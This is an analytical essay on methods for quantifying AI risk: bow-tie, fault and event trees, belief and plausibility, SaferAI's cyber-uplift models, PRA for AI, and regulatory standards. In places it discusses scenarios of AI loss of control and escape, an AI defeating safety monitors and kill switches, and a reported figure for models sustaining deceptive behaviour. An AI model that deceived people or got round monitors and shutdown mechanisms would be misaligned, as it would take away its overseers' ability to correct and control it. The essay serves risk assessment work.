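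Some inputs come from estimates of the final answer. The authors inferred the 0.18 for power-seeking partly from the survey's median estimate of a 5% risk of extinction. They note that their result agrees with expert estimates, but the agreement is weak confirmation because similar estimates went into the model.

Their sensitivity test also shows that the interval is too narrow. Moving only the six threat probabilities to their low ends gave 8.2%, and moving them to their high ends gave 17.9%. Both results are well outside the interval.

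Modelling the dependence properly would be laborious. Jackson and colleagues say that the assumption of independence is rarely justified, and point out that five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten inputs have 45. The left side of this bow tie has 23 inputs, which make 253 pairs. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes simulations with copulas, functions that make random inputs rise and fall together. However, an analyst would still have to decide how strongly to link the inputs, and the extra guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove.

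### The consequences on the right

The right side is supposed to work as an event tree. It has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each with two or three barriers meant to prevent it after people have lost control. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the probability of each consequence, given loss of control. These probabilities range from 0.225 to 0.39 and sum to about 1.62, but the probabilities of an event tree's branches have to sum to 1 because exactly one branch happens.

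The six consequences could instead be separate events, several of which might occur together. But then the study's severity score makes little sense. The study rates each consequence from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale, multiplies the rating by the consequence's probability and adds the results. It reports a score of 1.85, described as conditional on loss of control, but the inputs give about 14 on that condition, which is above the scale's maximum. Multiplying by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives 1.8, so the published figure evidently includes that chance.

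The mistake matters because the authors conclude from the low score that mitigation would work in most scenarios. Their inputs suggest otherwise, because if the six consequences are independent, at least one follows loss of control about 85% of the time.

Even that may be too optimistic. The study gives monitoring a 50% chance of failing before people lose control and the same chance afterwards. But after people lose control, the AI may have already defeated the monitors once, so the second figure should probably be higher, as with the containment building in the reactor example.

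### What guesses are good for

Even with correct arithmetic, the inputs would still have been guesses, which is partly why Carlucci and colleagues did not use numbers for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues explain why this problem is hard to avoid. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these AI models have never happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the modelling. The Lewis group's defence of expert guesses helps little here, because nobody has observed a superintelligence trying to escape.

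Defenders of quantification mostly concede that the totals are weak. Baum and colleagues think the details of their analysis are more informative than its numbers. Jackson and colleagues say that the aim is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and that the same safeguard could help most in two models with very different totals. That may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

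The bow tie study moved groups of barriers to the ends of their ranges and found that alignment techniques had the largest effect, raising or lowering the risk by about 10.5% of its value. International governance and shutdown mechanisms changed it by 5–6%, and access controls by about 4%. The study did not test limits on computing, which would have ranked first at about 11.5%. Every barrier has the same range, plus or minus 0.10, so a barrier's rank depends heavily on how many paths it appears on. Someone who drew the tree differently could get a different ranking without any new evidence about the safeguards.

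Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a ranking stays the same when different people supply the inputs. For this bow tie, different people should also redraw the paths.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express this kind of uncertainty. For example, if you have seen three faces of a fair six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the other three faces.

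- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars. The plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance, and closes when the information is complete. Lohn argues that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk. For example, he cites a measurement that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

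An analyst can write an expert's view as three numbers that sum to 1: confidence that the catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. If the analyst only partly trusts the expert, the first two shrink and the third grows. Suppose a policymaker considers the bow tie 30% reliable, Lohn's illustrative figure. Its 12.8% chance of losing control becomes a belief of about 4%, and its 87.2% chance of keeping control becomes about 26%. The other 70% is ignorance, which is added to the 4% belief to give a 74% plausibility of losing control.

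A range of 4% to 74% reflects what is known better than 11.3% to 14.4% does, but it gives a policymaker little to act on, and the 30% is another guess. Lohn accepts that people would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may do it worse than they do with probabilities because they have had less practice.

Combining experts' judgments is also awkward. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they leave the rest of their confidence unassigned, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, belief falls to 3% or 4% and plausibility to 4% or 32%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which would suit the bow tie's overlapping sources better.

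Lohn objects to assigning a probability to each possible number of stars on the hidden sides, because such distributions usually impose a shape that the evidence doesn't justify. The low, most likely and high values in the bow tie are an example, since nothing in its sources shows that kill switches fail between 50% and 70% of the time.

Belief and plausibility would be more useful for the separate inputs than for the total. A company can simulate attacks to measure how often a monitor fails, but nobody has comparable evidence on how often kill switches would fail against a superintelligent AI. Yet the bow tie gives monitoring a failure rate of 0.5 and kill switches 0.6, with equally wide ranges. Lohn would have analysts also assess the strength of the evidence that each barrier would fail and, separately, of the evidence that it would hold.

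## Tree methods adapted for AI misuse, and what rules and standards ask for

Misuse of AI is easier to quantify than loss of human control, because criminals attacked computer networks long before AI could help them, and some records exist of how often they succeeded. An analyst can start from those records and estimate only the difference AI makes, which researchers call uplift. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this, along with nine models of cyberattacks.

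### SaferAI's procedure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps:

1. Choose a narrow scenario: one type of attacker, one type of target and one type of attack.
2. Break the scenario into factors that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI, using past incidents and other records, and have an expert check the values.
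4. Choose a measurable indicator of AI ability for each factor. So far SaferAI has only used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is an expected amount of damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

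Modest changes in these factors multiply, as in this example with made-up numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.2% | 1.44 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $20.7 million | 2.07 | 100% |

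The last column divides the increase among the factors using SaferAI's method, which compares their logarithms because the factors multiply. The logarithm of 1.44 is half the logarithm of 2.07, so the higher chance of success accounts for half of the increase.

SaferAI uses a fault tree to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The analyst starts from a successful attack and works backward to the steps it needs, which are joined by an AND gate because all of them have to succeed. If there are several ways to carry out a step, SaferAI uses an OR gate when the attacker can try them all, and a CHOICE gate when trying one rules out the others. If there are two independent ways that each work 30% of the time, the step's chance of success is 51% with an OR gate and 30% with a CHOICE gate.

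SaferAI puts these pieces of tree inside a Bayesian network, and handles dependence better than the bow tie that gave a 12.8% chance of losing control. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, so multiplying these probabilities doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Each simulation run takes all its inputs from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces a high risk estimate, and the final range reflects the disagreement between experts instead of averaging it away. However, the method still treats the four main factors as independent, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had started to succeed more often.

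### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, and left out any objective an attack didn't need. They decided against attack trees, the cybersecurity counterpart of fault trees, because an analyst would have to draw each one for a particular network, which might not be typical, and data on particular networks are sparse.

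The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. Each expert had to make 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and $10,000 for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

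Few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity. That is probably a bigger obstacle to using human experts for all nine than money is, given that the 1975 reactor study cost about four million dollars.

In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than when they used none. Expected damage from phishing by amateurs increased the most. Expected damage was higher still when attackers used a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios.

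These results depend heavily on the language model's estimates. In the one scenario that both it and the human experts estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' figure for the total increase could be more than ten times as high. If the humans are right, the other eight risk models may greatly understate uplift. Nobody has measured the true values, so it is hard to tell whether they are. One of the nine gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability.

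In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's reasoning was that the AI tools of 2025 would get in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from the statistics. For quantities, they calculate the mean from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

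mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline values are 1, 2 and 30, which give a mean of 6.5. If the language model keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 4, the mean falls by two-thirds, to 2.2.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions, but think comparisons between scenarios could help set priorities. The narrowing problem weakens those comparisons too, because it lowers the estimate most where the baseline range was most lopsided.

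SaferAI also ran a small test of its expert review. It gave a reviewer 12 baseline probabilities, including three it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is some evidence that reviewers can catch bad inputs.

### PRA for AI

SaferAI starts from a crime and asks how AI would help, whereas Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system and ask what harm it could lead to. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they argue that a fault tree of components is not enough, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI may fail in ways its designers never considered.

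Their framework, PRA for AI, sorts a system's characteristics, or "aspects", into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or human psychology;
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or the natural world where harm would occur.

Each category branches through four further levels, down to individual hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, assumes it is as strong as it plausibly could be in this system, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor also considers harm from competence, from incompetence, and from combinations of the two. For example, an AI that plans well but misjudges side effects could competently carry out an unsafe plan.

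The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. Working forward, as in an event tree, they might go from advanced reasoning to manipulating people, and from there to a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. Working backward, as in a fault tree, they would start from that damage and ask what abilities, knowledge and access an AI would need to cause it. They also consider how harm could grow as it spreads through society.

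Assessors place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band instead of giving a single probability. SaferAI's methodology paper describes the likelihood as a product of three terms: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. If an assessor can only say that each term is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

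A range that wide may be all the evidence supports, and it is enough to separate urgent risks from remote ones. It is less useful for judging safeguards, because a safeguard could halve a risk and leave it in the same range.

### The completeness objection

A tree covers only the failures its analysts thought of, a limitation the Lewis group criticized in reactor risk analysis. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI, because people keep finding new uses for it.

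The example categories in SaferAI's methodology give 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, and its researchers modelled nine scenarios. Many of the combinations are unrealistic or nearly identical, so the share modelled, under 2%, doesn't show how much of the risk was covered. But the researchers favoured attacks that have happened before. They argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, which recurs every year, but weaker for catastrophes. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does a trillion dollars of damage adds ten billion dollars to the expected damage per year, even though no such attack happens in most years. SaferAI accepts that its method probably underestimates such extremes and recommends modelling them separately.

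Uplift is also hard to define for a new type of attack. If nobody attempts the attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that unforeseen attacks would need a different approach.

Even within a scenario, the diagram may omit some routes to success. The standard remedy is a "leak" term, λ, for the chance of success by a route that isn't in the diagram. For an OR gate this gives:

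P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the listed routes have a 5% chance of success and the unlisted ones independently have the same chance, the total is 9.75%. SaferAI set λ to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that it had left out some routes. A higher value would probably be more accurate, but someone would have to guess it, as with the "other" branches in Barrett and Baum's tree.

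SaferAI's better answer is to leave some steps broad. An expert estimating whether an attacker will get into a network can then allow for methods nobody wrote down, though different experts may imagine different attacks.

One commenter on SaferAI's summary took this further and proposed describing the AI to experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage. Experts could then allow for things the models leave out, such as that attacks might multiply once they become profitable, defenders might spend more, and governments might step in. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three older studies in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. It said it didn't know whether this advantage remains when the answers are combined.

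The commenter also argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the diagram, which then hides their disagreement. This is a good reason to collect direct estimates of the total as well as estimates for each step. The direct estimates would check the total calculated from the tree, and the tree would help explain where the risk comes from. SaferAI says it would like to collect both but has lacked the time and money.

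Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every hazard. They aim to sample hazards from every part of their taxonomy, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The taxonomy makes assessors look under every heading, including ones they would otherwise have skipped. The hazards it lists are only examples for assessors to add to, so they can still miss some.

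Assessors could estimate how many hazards they miss with a simple experiment, similar to how ecologists count animals. Suppose two teams independently assess the same system. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found roughly half of all hazards, which would put the total at about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they would have missed about ten. This estimate of missed hazards would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to overlook the same unusual possibilities.

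### What the 2026 workshop paper adds

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published their paper on open problems, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. They argue that classical PRA fits AI poorly for several reasons besides the lack of a fixed list of failures. An AI can fail in ways that hide its errors. Its abilities at different steps of an attack tend to improve together, so the steps are not independent. Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, sometimes within a single attack, while a tree shows one fixed sequence.

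The workshop paper compares SaferAI's method with one proposed in January 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to judge whether a threat has crossed a level of risk that should trigger action. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, so the methods differ mainly in what the networks represent.

| | SaferAI's scenario models | Network for setting thresholds |
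|---|---|---|
| What the diagram shows | The steps of one type of attack | Causes across the whole system, including defences |
| Main question | How much damage to expect, and from which steps | Whether to pause a release or require an audit |
| Main weaknesses | Covers few scenarios, assumes that defences stay the same | Can't show feedback loops directly, may need a very large number of probabilities |

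The workshop paper recommends using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and does not choose a best method. Its authors include Wisakanto and people who worked on each method, so it is not an independent assessment of any of them. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that did best in the past, but risk modellers can't, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to compare their models against. Agreement between AI risk models is also weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts.

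Participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they leave out so many scenarios. On this view, the estimates can help compare safeguards but can't show that a system is safe. The totals from SaferAI's models may not even be lower bounds. Omitting scenarios makes the totals too low, but the models also assume that defenders don't improve and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which could make the totals too high.

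The paper suggests partial ways to validate a model. Analysts can vary an input to see how much the total changes, or run randomized trials that compare novices with and without AI on part of an attack. They can also keep a list of the model's assumptions and revise it when a much more capable AI or a new type of attack appears. None of this would show that the model includes every important pathway. Some participants worried about using language models as experts, because the approach is new and little evidence supports it. Jackson and colleagues add that these estimators are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

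SaferAI has proposed a harder test. One of its models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incident data when it published its summary.

### What rules and standards require

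The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model large-scale risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define them and that experts have no consensus on what they are. A developer could therefore use a fault tree, a Bayesian network or another method.

California's SB 53 covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. It requires developers to publish risk assessments but doesn't set an acceptable probability. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company that calculated a probability of catastrophe would have no official limit to compare it with.

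Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also want guarantees against the worst outcomes, because every industry they studied combines guarantees with probabilities. They acknowledge that the opacity of current AI makes strong guarantees hard to give.

Technical standards explain how to use the trees but don't require them for general-purpose AI. IEC 31010, the standard GovAI's reviewers selected from, includes both techniques in its general list. IEC 61025, on fault trees, and IEC 62502, on event trees, are general engineering standards. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI, but Wisakanto and colleagues criticize it for focusing on organisational processes instead of quantifying risk. The European standards being prepared for the AI Act mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software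 for screening job applicants, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models.

### What AI companies publish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that several companies use threat modelling to manage cyber risk. Threat modelling means mapping how attackers could use AI to cause harm, which is similar to drawing a tree without numbers. But the companies' published safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company can report that a model is below such a threshold without estimating how likely harm is.

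In December 2025, a former reliability engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, knew of no AI company that had published an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Little seems to have changed by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues described current practice as capability tests, qualitative safety arguments and scattered quantitative studies.

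Outside researchers have gone further. GovAI, whose 2023 review left out fault and event trees, has since published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models this kind of misuse by dividing the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It uses past cases and a pilot survey of experts. Like SaferAI's researchers, GovAI chose a single bounded scenario and looked for the step that most limits attackers.
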